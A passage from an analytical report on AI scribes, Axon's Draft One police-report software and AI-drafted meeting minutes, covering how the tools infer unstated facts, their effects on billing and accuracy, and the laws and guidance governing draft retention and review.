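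Adopters gained 0.04 units per visit and 1.81 units per week. The researchers valued the weekly gain at $3,044 a year for each doctor. At that rate, the gain per visit was worth only about $1.30. Part of the weekly gain came from 0.8 additional visits a week. Insurers did not reject a larger share of adopters' claims. But doctors chose whether to use the scribe, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra units reflected more care, more accurate coding or exaggeration.

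Aslim and colleagues found a much larger effect in July 2026. They followed 1,868 doctors as a health network gave them access to Abridge's scribe at different times. Output rose by about 35 work units per doctor per month, with five or six more visits and about three more visits billed at the two highest levels of complexity. They describe the rise as 21%, but 35 is only about 15% of the earlier average of 226.8 they give.

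The paper also concludes that the shift to more complex visits reflects care that doctors really delivered. It argues, plausibly, that fuller notes let doctors bill for work they used to leave undocumented, but it does not test this against the recordings.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined claims from six health systems that had adopted scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the higher levels rose by 13.5 to 19.5 percentage points for new patients and by 7.4 to 11.8 for established patients. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of scribes because the study had no comparison group, most of the period came before scribes were common, and the rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021.

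Billing can rise without a scribe naming more conditions, and there are fewer figures on diagnoses than on billing. Dai and colleagues cite two. At Riverside Health in Virginia, doctors documented 14% more diagnoses per visit of the kind that raise Medicare Advantage payments, according to an analysis published by Abridge. In a 2024 study at Texas Oncology, documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. Some of the additional diagnoses may not have been mentioned during the visit, but others were probably conditions that doctors had already been discussing without writing them down.

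A randomised trial gives some support to the second explanation. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a 24-week trial of Abridge's scribe, with 66 practitioners and more than 71,000 notes, in which compliance with diagnosis-coding rules improved. If doctors had been leaving out real conditions, a scribe can make coding more accurate while also increasing revenue.

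In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, linked AI-assisted hospital coding to $942 million in extra costs (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*). Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that about $650 million of this came from secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after bowel surgery, which software may derive from "single laboratory values". It also reports that the insurers found no matching change in treatment.

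This is the same kind of inference as the one from metformin to diabetes, but the analysis covers coding software, not scribes, and relies on claims data. A low blood count after surgery may also be real anaemia that needed no treatment. The American Hospital Association calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population, though both sides have money at stake. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health has announced a study of Medicare claims on whether the number of recorded diagnoses changes when clinicians adopt scribes.

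### Literal notes in one country, fuller notes in another

Device rules encourage companies to keep notes literal, but their customers have a financial reason to want more diagnoses. These pressures mostly apply in different countries. Australia and Britain have the stricter device tests, while the clearest financial incentive is in the United States, where the FDA leaves more room for suggestions. Dai and colleagues note that some payments in England also depend on recorded diagnoses, but think scribes may have less scope to shift revenue there.

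A company that sells in several countries could therefore offer a scribe that records only what was said in Sydney and one that names more conditions in Virginia. Some companies already advertise that their scribes can maximise the number and severity of recorded diagnoses, according to the health economist Hannah Neprash in NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

American insurers have begun to respond. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically reduced many claims for complex visits by one billing level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. The policy may discourage exaggerated bills, but it also gives clinics another reason to want notes that explicitly state every condition.

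Dai and colleagues recommend that clinics make doctors actively review each diagnosis instead of accepting it by default, and that auditors compare a random sample of signed notes with the audio. The comparison would show whether anyone had said "diabetes". Auditors would have to make it quickly, because the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings and transcripts for 30 days. The GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, warns that some tools may not store them at all.

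## Police reports that leave blanks for what was not said

Axon, the world's largest maker of police body cameras, sells software called Draft One that writes police reports from the speech a camera recorded. To keep speculation out, the draft has a bracketed blank for the officer to fill in wherever a report would normally include something nobody said, such as how the officer measured a car's speed. A clinical scribe built this way would write "Continue metformin [INSERT reason]" and leave the doctor to fill in the diagnosis.

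A police report is often the only official account of an incident. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) describes how it shapes decisions about detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. The officer who signs it also has more at stake than most doctors do in a routine note, because the report may have to justify the officer's own search, arrest or use of force. The officer therefore has little reason to question an inference that helps to justify those actions.

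### From the recording to the signed report

The camera uploads its audio over a mobile network, and software transcribes it. According to the launch announcement in Police Magazine, a draft is available within five minutes of an incident's end. The software does not use the video.

Adams, Barter and colleagues tested Draft One with a police department in New Hampshire for *No Man's Hand* (2024). They report that the officer also enters the type of crime, its severity and whether anyone was arrested. A language model, GPT-4 at the time, then writes a narrative that covers, in a standard order, the background, what the officer did, how the suspect reacted, and the basis for suspicion or probable cause (the grounds American police need for an arrest). The last part resembles the assessment in a clinical note, since officers, like clinicians, often don't say their reasoning aloud.

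The model's input includes the officer's entries as well as the audio transcript, although a company statement in Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* describes the draft as coming "strictly from the audio transcript". If the entries include an assault and an arrest, the model may interpret an ambiguous remark in light of them.

Axon also says it calibrated Draft One to prevent speculation and embellishment. According to Popular Science's *Cops are using AI software to write police reports*, among other changes, Axon adjusted the model's "creativity dial", presumably the setting usually called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word. A low setting should reduce odd inventions, but the model can still make inferences, because the most likely next word may itself be an inference. For example, an AI scribe at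 the lowest setting could still write "diabetes" after a discussion of metformin and HbA1c.

The officer then edits the draft and fills in or deletes the blanks. A July 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that wants police to stop using such software, describes the last steps. The officer signs an acknowledgement that Draft One generated the report and that the officer has reviewed it and made it match his or her recollection. The officer can then copy the text into the department's own system. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window.

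### Seven blanks in a traffic stop

Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* opens with a sample draft in which an officer stops a silver Toyota for speeding in a school zone, checks the driver's licence and lets him go with a warning. The draft contains seven blanks, several of them for details a careful colleague would ask about. These include how the speed was measured, which matters if the driver disputes it, and why the officer chose a warning over a citation, which only the officer knows.

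The text between the blanks also goes beyond what a microphone can pick up.

| In the draft | What the audio could show | Does the draft mark it? |
|---|---|---|
| How the officer measured the speed | Nothing, unless he mentioned it | Yes, with a blank |
| Why he gave a warning | His reasons, if he said them aloud | Yes, with a blank |
| "The driver acknowledged the infraction" | The driver's words, which could be anything from "I was speeding" to "Oh, sorry" | No |
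| "the name on the license, Mike" | The officer called him Mike | No |
| The officer returned the licence "after a brief check" | A pause, or a call over the radio | Only in part: a blank asks what the checks were, but the text already states that there was one |
| Both of them left the scene | Goodbyes, perhaps an engine | No |

Axon does not print the conversation, so the officer may have read the name aloud or announced that he was leaving. Most of these statements are probably true, and the one about the name hardly matters. "Acknowledged the infraction" is different because it describes an admission. If the driver only apologised, the draft contains an admission he did not make, which could be used as evidence against him.

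Some of the blanks also presuppose an answer. "Method of speed determination" implies that the officer had a method, although he may have judged the speed by eye. Another blank is for any final safety advice. The recording would have captured this advice if the officer had given it aloud, but an officer who wants to fill in every blank might add advice he usually gives.

### "Yeah", a gesture and a threat

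People often say "yeah" to show that they are listening. EFF asks whether Draft One would treat a suspect's "yeah" as agreement or even a confession. It also asks where a phrase like "the subject made a threatening gesture" would come from, since a gesture makes no sound. The officer might have added it after seeing the gesture, or the software might have assumed it from a raised voice. EFF does not claim to have found such errors, but presents these as questions that nobody can answer from a finished report.

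Criminal Legal News' *AI Generated Police Reports Must Have Guardrails* adds the example of an officer who shouts, "The suspect has a gun!" A report could state that the officer saw a gun or only that the officer shouted those words. The shout is good evidence that the officer believed there was a gun, but weaker evidence that there was one. Draft One writes in the first person (the sample has "I, Officer John Smith"), so when a colleague shouts about a gun, the report could easily say that the signing officer saw it.

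In all these cases the software has words to work with, so it has no obvious reason to insert a blank. It has to classify what kind of statement the words were, and the strict standard gives little help with that. A report could avoid the problem by quoting the words without interpreting them, as in "I asked if he had been drinking and he said 'yeah.'" A court could then listen to the recording and decide what he meant.

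A worse failure occurred in a test reported in Australia in October 2026, where the draft recorded threats although the woman had said there were none (Sainsbury, 2026, *AI and the police. Axon's phantom officers and a vanishing audit trail*). On Abridge's support scale this is a contradiction, not an inference, and even the most lenient reviewer should reject it. A hurried signer could miss it, though, because threats are common in police reports. The draft didn't need a blank for the details of any threats, since the woman had already answered.

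The best-known error is less worrying. In Heber City, Utah, a draft report said that an officer had turned into a frog. The software had treated dialogue from a film playing in the background as part of the incident, according to *draft one*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts by Cushing, Maass and Masnick. This fault differs from inferring something unsaid, because the words were spoken but did not belong in the record. No prosecutor would believe that an officer became a frog, but if the television had been showing a crime drama, the same fault could have put a believable threat in the report.

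Officers can reduce the need for inference by saying more aloud. Adams and colleagues describe training in which officers learned to narrate their actions and observations and to record a spoken summary, because earlier testing had shown that this made drafts more accurate and detailed. Some clinicians who use Abridge's scribe have adopted the same habit. It carries an extra risk for police, because the officer may be a party to the dispute. If an officer says "he's reaching for something", that claim enters the transcript, and a draft that repeats it will match the transcript whether or not the suspect moved. The video might contradict the officer, but the software does not use it.

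### What the evaluations measured

Axon commissioned its own comparison of finished reports. Twenty-four outside experts in policing, criminal law, and equity and inclusion scored 118 narratives. Officers had written half of these alone and had drafted the other half with the software and then edited them. Two experts reviewed each narrative without knowing which kind it was.

| Score out of 5 | Officer alone | With Draft One |
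|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Only the differences in terminology and coherence were statistically significant. Axon attributes the results partly to its calibration against speculation, which it says "ensures that the generated narratives remain factual and reliable". The study cannot support that claim, because accuracy was not one of the five scores. The reviewers judged how well each narrative read and whether it seemed complete and fair. If the software had guessed an unspoken detail, the guess could have raised the narrative's completeness score even if it was wrong. The reviewers also saw only what officers had submitted, so the study does not show how much the officers had to remove.

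Axon also found that reports written with Draft One used fewer "very active" words for what suspects did, such as "run" as opposed to "walk", and suggests that this may better protect the presumption of innocence. But Draft One may use fewer of these words simply because it works from audio, which gives little evidence of how anyone moved. If the suspect did run, the milder report is less accurate.

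In the New Hampshire trial, Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 85 patrol officers in Manchester either to use Draft One or to write as usual, and compared how long 755 reports took from opening to submission. They found no significant time saving. Among reports that took less than an hour, those in the Draft One group took about 0.4 minutes longer, with a margin of error of roughly three minutes either way. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant saving.

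The result conflicts with Axon's advertising, which quoted a Colorado department as saving 82% of its report-writing time. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, that figure came from officers' own estimates. The trial timed the whole report, including the forms officers complete for each person and piece of property, so Draft One may have saved some time on the narrative that didn't show in the total. Adams and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that many officers already use templates for common incidents, and filling in the blanks in a draft may not be very different.

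Officers' impressions were more favourable than the timings. In a survey after the trial, reported in *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025), 48% of those who had used the software thought it saved them time. Supervisors also thought reports had become better and more complete.

Supervisors who did not know which reports involved AI reached a different view. Adams and other researchers gave 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 senior officers, who had spent an average of 21.8 years approving such reports. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes AI-written police reports, adds that 20 of the 80 came from Draft One. The officers did no better than chance at identifying these, and approved about 22% of both the Draft One reports and the others.

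Overall quality did not differ reliably, but the reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. Adams estimates that using AI would move an average report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The reviewers also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, yet approved them just as often. The accuracy result is fairly weak evidence because it rests on only 20 AI-assisted reports and a p-value of 0.038 on one of six scores. It also reflects only perceived accuracy. A supervisor may notice that a report is vague or inconsistent, but cannot know from the text alone that a driver said "yeah" without meaning it.

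So there is some evidence that the reports lack information and none that they save officers time, but these studies did not count how often a draft added something the recording did not support. *One note in three* counted such additions in clinical scribes' notes by comparing each note with its transcript. A similar study of police reports would need the recordings and the first drafts.

### What becomes of a blank

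While the officer is editing the report, a blank works well for marking what was not said. It makes the omission visible without supplying a guess, and it is harder to overlook than a hedge.

An officer can delete a blank without filling it. If the officer deletes the bracket from "The speed limit is 25 miles per hour. [INSERT method of speed determination]", what remains is a complete sentence, and later readers can't tell that the software had flagged something as missing. If the officer does not remember, an honest report would read "I do not recall how I determined the speed", but deleting the bracket is quicker. Blanks would protect later readers better if the officer had to fill each one with an answer, "not known" or "not applicable", and if that entry stayed in the report.

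Filling in the blanks also takes time. EFF reports that the police department in Anchorage, Alaska, gave up Draft One after a three-month trial because it did not save enough time. Reviewing the drafts took up much of the time the software had saved, and the audio did not capture things that officers had seen but not mentioned. Cushing and colleagues report that Manchester also dropped the software. The ACLU notes that customers have reported worse results with pursuits and traffic accidents. Much of what matters in both is movement, so a strict draft has to leave much for the officer to add.

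As with any selective marking, the blanks may lead an officer to trust the text between them, and "acknowledged the infraction" needs more care than most of the blanks. To guard against careless signing, Axon also lets departments require a minimum amount of editing, and its software can put deliberate errors in the draft for the officer to find. These measures should catch an officer who reads nothing, but they are less useful against plausible inferences. A planted error has to be obvious enough for any attentive reader to spot, and an officer could meet an editing requirement by filling in the blanks and leaving every inference in place.

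EFF found that Axon had told a Colorado police department about a bug that, at least three times, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

Reading the draft can change what even an attentive officer remembers. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report of it. Some of the reports contained errors, which made those readers' memory of the incident worse. Actively looking for mistakes largely prevented this, and so did watching body-camera footage.

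These participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who was there should have a stronger memory of it. But under the acknowledgement in Draft One, officers check the draft against their memory, which a wrong draft may alter. Checking the draft against the video would be safer and would also show the gestures that the audio missed. But it would take longer, and departments buy the software to save time.

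### Why the first draft matters

If a finished report contains "the subject made a threatening gesture", the video may show whether the gesture happened, but not whether the officer or the software wrote the sentence. A court or a police chief would want to know, because an officer who invented a threat has lied, while one who overlooked the software's invention has been careless. The first draft would usually show who wrote the sentence, as well as which blanks the officer deleted and how much the officer changed.

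Draft One did not keep that draft when EFF investigated. One of Axon's product managers told police customers that this was "by design", explaining that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". He meant that lawyers could ask for any draft that existed. Another Axon representative argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version of a report.

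The comparison with a word processor is fair for the officer's own revisions but fits the first draft poorly, because the officer did not write it. EFF argues that there are two records, one from Axon and one from the officer. Keeping both would help honest officers too, since it could show that a mistake began with the software.

Axon's other replies are about openness in the use of AI. Axon told the Business and Human Rights Centre in writing that safeguards make the use of Draft One "visible at every stage" and that controls keep officers involved in decisions. It also told Ars Technica that officers remain responsible for their reports, that saving only the final version is standard practice, and that the system logs each use and includes a disclaimer by default.

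The logs record that an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the draft contained. The disclaimer makes AI-assisted reports easier to find. When EFF asked departments for lists of these reports, the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which required a disclaimer, found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for the product's name. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not produce a list.

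### What lawmakers and prosecutors require

California's *Penal Code section 13663* requires departments to keep the first draft. The governor approved the law, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect earlier, on 7 May 2025, but requires less.

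| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in the report | Must state that AI wrote all or part of it, and name the program | Must state that it contains AI-generated content |
| What the officer confirms | Has reviewed the report, and its facts are true and correct | Has read and reviewed the report for accuracy |
| First draft | The department keeps it for as long as the report | No requirement |
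| Audit trail | Must identify who used the AI and any footage it worked from | No requirement |
| Marks on individual inferences | No requirement | No requirement |

California law defines the first draft as the one produced solely by AI, so it should still contain every blank and every inference. A police department there can lawfully use Draft One only if it keeps those drafts, and the product was not designed to keep them when EFF examined it. Under the law, a draft is also not the officer's statement, which seems sensible because a lawyer might otherwise treat the software's mistake as the officer's earlier account. That section of the law doesn't cover who may see the drafts, so defence lawyers may have to ask a court for access.

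The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have gone further by making departments publish which safeguards their software offers, including minimum editing and planted errors, and whether officers can switch them off. The bill passed the state Senate with no votes against it but died in the House on 6 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

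In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, became the first in the country to announce that it would not accept police narratives written with AI, according to *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) by Fair and Just Prosecution, an organisation that works with elected prosecutors. In a memo published by GeekWire, the office acknowledged that writing reports takes a great deal of officers' time, but raised concerns about the products then on sale, including their handling of confidential information. It did not rule out accepting such reports once they become reliable. Fair and Just Prosecution wants independent tests with public results, so that lawyers and officers can judge how often the software makes mistakes.

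Others have focused on disclosure. EFF reports that before state law required a notice in each report, the district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, suggested one. Grigg's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026) reports that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which prosecutes crimes in and around Phoenix, Arizona, emailed police agencies in November 2026 about disclosing AI in written narratives.

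A notice that AI was used doesn't show which sentences are doubtful, but it gives a prosecutor a reason to compare the report with the recording before relying on an admission or a threat. Even a ban like King County's depends on officers disclosing their use of AI, because prosecutors are unlikely to pick out AI-assisted reports if 92 experienced supervisors could not.

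## Minutes of meetings where nobody states the decision

If nobody at a meeting states the decision, the people who were there may each remember a different one, so the draft minutes can contain a blank that nobody can fill. In a draft police report, the officer can usually fill in a blank because he knows the missing fact, such as how he measured a car's speed.

In an invented example, the three directors of a small Australian charity meet in May to discuss their office. Ruth, the chair, says the lease will renew for three years unless they give notice by 30 June. "Mill Road is eight thousand a year cheaper," says Tom, the treasurer. "I went round it again last week." Dev says it's a long way from the station. "It is, but I don't know where else we'd find eight thousand," Tom replies. For a few seconds nobody speaks. Then Ruth says, "Well, somebody would have to write to the landlord," and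 Tom says, "I've still got his address from last time." "Fine, let's do that," says Ruth, and moves on to the summer fair.

They have probably decided to give notice on the office, which would be a reasonable inference on Abridge's scale. Their agreement to rent Mill Road is more doubtful, because "that" may refer only to the letter. Tom seems to be the person who will write it, but he could have added "so I'll send it to you" without contradicting himself. Dev objected and then fell silent, and a recording would not show whether he was nodding or shaking his head.

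### How much the minute-taker may add

Many American clubs and associations run their meetings by *Robert's Rules of Order*. According to Jim Slaughter's *Minutes*, minutes under these rules record what the meeting did, not what members said. The secretary writes down each main motion as the meeting adopted it, and who proposed it. Because the secretary copies the wording, there is almost no room for inference about decisions. Ruth's board had no motion, so a secretary who followed the rule would have no decision to record. According to civility.co's *10 Common Questions About Minutes*, minutes matter most when an organisation has to defend its legitimacy or show that its actions match its earlier decisions. If Tom did write to the landlord, the charity would have nothing to show that he had the board's authority.

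Western Michigan University (2026) goes further, telling student organisations to identify action items, deadlines and the people responsible, and to record what the meeting decided, "not what participants wish they had said afterward". These two instructions conflict in Ruth's meeting, because a secretary could name someone responsible for the letter only by adding something the directors should have said but didn't.

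Company boards also want their minutes to show why they decided something. *Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025), a joint statement by the Australian Institute of Company Directors and the Governance Institute of Australia, recommends including the key points of discussion and the broad reasons for each decision, so that someone who was absent can follow both. A secretary may therefore sum up six questions by writing that the board tested its understanding of a risk. The statement advises against reporting who said what, partly because directors sometimes argue for a view they don't hold in order to test it. Dev's remark would normally become "The board considered the distance from the station."

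This freedom to summarise doesn't extend to votes. The institutes say that each director must actively support a resolution, oppose it or expressly abstain, and that minutes should record any votes against and abstentions. Dev did none of these when he stayed silent in the meeting, and careful drafting of the minutes can't fix that.

Hansard, the official report of debates in the UK Parliament, mainly records what people said, though it also reports decisions and votes. Its own description is "substantially verbatim", with repetitions and obvious mistakes removed. Under the full rule in Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, the report "leaves out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech" (quoted in Feldman 2025, *Unfit for Hansard*). Eagles, a linguistics student who watched the reporters at work, thought the editing changed speech more than this description suggests.

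Even a small addition that gets the facts right can misrepresent what a speaker said. In May 1991, the Prime Minister, John Major, told the Commons what the British Medical Association was saying "in its own magazine". His staff checked the draft report, as ministers' staff normally did, and gave a sub-editor the name of the magazine he had quoted. The sub-editor assumed it was the association's own magazine and added the name. According to the Speaker's statement in Hansard (1991), this inadvertently changed the sense of the answer, and Hansard printed a correction. The name was apparently right, but the magazine didn't belong to the association, so the new wording hid Major's mistake.

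Cuts also cause disputes. In 1998 the MP Peter Robinson complained that a pledge by Tony Blair about disarmament in Northern Ireland had disappeared from the report. He cited a press agency's version, quoted in Hansard (1998), in which Blair's reply included the words "The answer to your question is, yes". According to The Independent's *Politics*, the Speaker, Betty Boothroyd, found that the editor had treated the text in the normal way and that it accurately reflected Blair's comments. An editor deciding whether to cut a politician's "yes" has to judge whether it was a promise or just a way to begin a sentence, much as Draft One has to interpret a suspect's "yeah".

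Under the Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement*, reporters may clarify a confusing passage in a debate, but they keep closer to the spoken words on politically sensitive subjects. They should generally record committee witnesses' exact words, even when these are confusing.

### Three versions of one minute

An AI assistant could write up the discussion of the lease in any of these ways.

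| Version | Draft minute |
|---|---|
| Literal | "The office lease renews for three years unless the charity gives notice by 30 June. The treasurer reported that Mill Road is $8,000 a year cheaper. A director said that it is a long way from the station. The chair said that somebody would have to write to the landlord. The treasurer said that he had the address. The chair said, 'Fine, let's do that.'" |
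| Inferred | "The board resolved to give notice on the office and move to Mill Road, saving $8,000 a year. Action: Tom to write to the landlord by 30 June." |
| Inferred and marked | "The board agreed to give notice on the office lease [inferred; no motion or vote]. Action: write to the landlord by 30 June [owner not named; Tom has the address]. [Did the board also agree to take Mill Road? Chair to confirm.]" |

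Suppose nobody writes the letter and the charity has to pay three more years of rent. Tom could say he had only offered an address, Ruth could say she thought he was offering to write, and the literal minute would be consistent with both accounts. A new director who wanted to know whether the board had decided to leave would have to ask the people quarrelling about it.

Under the inferred minute, Tom would take the blame for neglecting a task he may never have accepted, and Dev would be a party to the move. An office manager who relied on the minute might already have signed a lease on Mill Road. Under Australian law, properly signed minutes are evidence of what a board resolved unless someone proves otherwise, so Tom and Dev would be at a disadvantage if they disputed the record. The AICD and Governance Institute of Australia warn that courts invariably give minutes more weight than a director's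 memory. They cite the 2012 judgment on James Hardie, a building materials company whose directors disputed minutes recording that they had approved a public announcement.

Yet if Tom had sent the letter, the inferred minute would have served everyone well. It is short, people can see from it what to do, and the guesses in it are probably right more often than not. Many informal meetings depend on a secretary who writes this way.

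The marked version is the best of the three if it reaches Ruth the next morning, when she can answer the questions in it in a minute and Tom still has weeks to write. It is a poor final record because brackets left in the approved minutes would show that the board had known in May that nobody was responsible for the letter. The directors' answers should replace the marks before the minutes are approved.

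Ruth could also have prevented the problem by asking, "So we're giving notice, and Tom's writing the letter?" The two Australian institutes suggest training directors to help the software through clear communication and chairing.

### What tests of meeting software have found

*Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reported that language models' summaries of meetings often contained hallucinations, omissions and irrelevant material. The researchers had the software extract facts from the transcript, score them for importance and group them by theme before writing anything. This reduced hallucination and omission by two points on a five-point scale. The method seems well suited to meetings where people state their decisions, but in Ruth's meeting nobody does, and the only facts to extract are a silence and the word "Fine".

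Scores for whole summaries don't show how often the software gets decisions and tasks wrong. Two newer tests, both by companies that make meeting assistants, come closer to measuring this, and also describe what the makers expect the software to do. *Evaluation-as-Search*, from Microsoft (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), says that assistants such as Microsoft Copilot answer questions about decisions and action items, and that organisations "increasingly treat" the answers "as authoritative records". *OSynth*, from the notetaking company Otter (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), tests systems that produce a summary, an outline and a list of tasks with their owners. It acknowledges that a system with only the audio must infer the owners' names from mentions in the conversation.

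The Microsoft researchers used a language model to write the kinds of questions a participant might ask about each of 20 real meetings. Three OpenAI models, all now superseded, answered the questions, and a judge model scored each answer against the transcript. The question-writing system learned which kinds of question led to bad answers and wrote more of those. It found 1,049 failures, which a language model sorted into eight categories. This table shows five of the categories, with invented examples from Ruth's meeting.

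| Type of failure | Share of failures | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident paraphrase | 27.3% | "Tom confirmed that no other savings were possible" |
| Unjustified quantification | 16.9% | "Most directors supported the move" |
| Speaker misattribution | 16.0% | "Tom said, 'Fine, let's do that'" |
| Overstated finality of a decision | 13.4% | "The board resolved to move to Mill Road" |
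| Fabricated or over-specified action item | 10.4% | "Tom to write to the landlord by Friday" |

Nearly a quarter of the failures were about decisions that sounded too final or tasks that were invented or too detailed. This is a share of the failures, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of decisions in AI-drafted minutes are wrong. The best of the three models failed on 5.2% of the questions and the weakest on 15.3%, and the questions were deliberately harder than usual. In a comparison on five of the meetings, the full search found failures at about two and a half times the rate of a version that chose the type of question at random. The category for tasks combines fabricated tasks with real ones that were given an unsupported owner or date.

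Weaker models mixed up speakers more often, while the strongest model stood out for inventing action items. Ferracane and colleagues saw a similar shift in summaries of everyday dialogue. The strongest model failed on 7.0% of questions about product design meetings but only 3.4% of those about parliamentary sessions, where people take turns to speak. However, its errors on parliamentary sessions were more often severe.

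Otter's researchers measured how often software names the right owner for a task. They simulated 160 organisations, with 570 hours of synthetic meetings and related emails, slides and staff lists, and ran their tests on 238 of the meetings. With only the audio, a set of OpenAI models named the right owner for 48.5% of the tasks it listed. This rose to 69.0% when the models also had the related documents and samples of each person's voice. Google's Gemini models improved from 6.9% to 63.0%, but their results aren't comparable with the OpenAI models' because they got no credit for a partly correct name.

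Much of the improvement came from getting names right. In one case the software called the owner "Bevan" when it had only the audio, and "Devin" when it also had its own notes of earlier meetings. It got the real name, Devon Ashby, only when it had all the context. Such context would keep an assistant from misspelling Tom's name but couldn't establish whether he had agreed to write the letter. It might even make a wrong guess more likely if it included an old email showing that Tom wrote to the landlord last time.

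The test also assumes that every task has a correct owner. Leaving the owner blank would presumably score no better than guessing wrong, so a developer who tuned a product on this measure would have a reason to make it guess.

Short remarks such as "Fine, let's do that" are especially easy to lose. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes how transcription software can merge a brief remark with someone else's longer one and credit both to the same person. If Ruth's words were merged into Tom's, he would appear to have approved his own proposal. To make the summaries more specific, the researchers also told their model to credit an important opinion only to the person who first expressed it, not to those who agreed. That is sensible in a summary of views, but minutes need to show who agreed, because agreement turns a proposal into a decision.

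Minutes can also be wrong when the words and speakers are right. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in dialogue summaries, includes "wrong linking", where a summary joins the wrong pieces of information from the conversation. A minute that linked Ruth's "that" to Mill Road instead of the letter could be an example. A reviewer who searched the transcript would find both pieces and might well approve the sentence.

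### Approval at the next meeting

Boards have no common practice for using AI yet. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), a survey of American governance professionals in March and April, describes adoption as early-stage and inconsistent. In November 2026 the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, the professional body for company secretaries, published guidance titled *Digital Boardroom Governance*. Its public summary raises the question of which record is authoritative if the recording, the transcript and the approved minutes differ.

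Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026), a law firm's briefing that draws on this guidance, says the minutes should be the record of the meeting once the board has approved them at its next meeting. It treats AI transcripts and summaries as temporary aids. Whoever prepares the minutes should look for omissions, misattributions and lost context, and should check any list of actions an AI produces. The firm gives the example of a draft that reports a decision about the workforce while the board is still weighing its options. This could prematurely trigger a legal duty to consult employees and make the other options harder to pursue.

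The Australian institutes warn that software given the board papers as well as the transcript may follow management's recommendation and miss the directors' challenges to it. If Tom had circulated a paper in favour of Mill Road, an assistant would have had much more reason to infer that the board agreed with him, and could more easily have overlooked Dev's objection.

Before minutes are approved, several people who heard the conversation can read the draft, and they may want different things from it. Clinical notes and police reports usually lack this check. Dev has a good reason to object to a sentence that commits him to Mill Road. But Ruth's board doesn't meet again until July, after the deadline for the letter. By then the draft may have altered what the directors remember of the discussion, as happened to the readers in Spearing and colleagues' experiment.

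Approving minutes can also create the decision they record. A doctor who signs a note that says "diabetes" doesn't give the patient diabetes, but a board that approves "The board resolved to move to Mill Road" has arguably now decided to move. If the directors approve the minutes as routine business without reading them closely, the software's guess may become the charity's decision. If they do want to move, they should pass a new resolution in July and date it July.

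People who check a record can introduce their own errors, as Major's staff did. A time limit on corrections at least settles the text. At the Scottish Parliament, speakers can suggest corrections for 20 days, after which the report becomes final, according to the Scottish Parliament's *About the Official Report*.

### Whether to keep the recording

Clifford Chance advises companies to delete the AI material once the board has approved the minutes, unless they must preserve it for litigation, an investigation or a request for information. The AICD and Governance Institute of Australia likewise want the signed minutes to be the only permanent record. Opponents in a lawsuit can demand any recording that still exists and quote parts of it out of context, and directors who know this may speak less freely. British companies must keep board minutes for at least ten years, and those without a clear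 policy might have to keep leftover transcripts too.

This is the opposite of California's rule for police reports, which requires departments to keep the AI's first draft. The difference is partly justified, because directors can correct their own minutes, while a suspect can't approve the officer's report. But employees, members and creditors don't approve a board's minutes either, and they may need to know what it really decided. Advice from directors' institutes and company lawyers will naturally give more weight to the company's legal exposure than to these groups.

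A company that plans to delete the recording still needs it until the minutes are final. Clifford Chance recommends short retention periods and automatic deletion as the default. If a board meets every three months and its software deletes recordings after 30 days, the directors will have no recording to check the minutes against when they approve them. The Australian institutes advise that the company secretary should still take notes, which would help if the notes are kept until the minutes are approved.

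Recordings have limits as evidence too. According to Hansard (1991), the Speaker who dealt with the complaint about Major's answer told MPs that his predecessors had consistently refused to treat tapes as a check on the official report. He had still consulted a transcript to find out what Major said. A recording of Ruth's meeting would show that she said "Fine, let's do that" and that nobody called a vote. Only Dev could explain what he meant by keeping quiet, and it would be better to ask him before the lease renews.

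## Witness statements, asylum interviews and social-work notes

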